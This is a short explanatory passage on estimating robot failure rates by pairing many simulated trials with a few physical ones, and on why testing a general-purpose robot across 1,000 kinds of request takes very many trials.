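Sinha and colleagues also suggest combining many simulated trials with a few physical ones. Suppose a robot fails in 8% of 10,000 simulated trials, and the team repeats 100 of those trials on the physical robot. In six of them only the physical robot fails, and in one only the simulated robot does. The estimated physical failure rate is therefore about five percentage points higher than the simulated rate, or 13%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 165 physical trials alone. The gain is modest because the simulated and physical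 outcomes differ in seven of the 100 pairs, and more simulation can't reduce the uncertainty this creates.

A general-purpose robot needs many more trials because it accepts many different requests. Testing each of 1,000 kinds of request separately for a failure rate below 1% would take at least 299,000 trials, or about 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A random sample of 299 requests could bound the average failure rate, but if one request in 1,000 involves handing someone a knife, there is a 74% chance that the sample includes no such requests.
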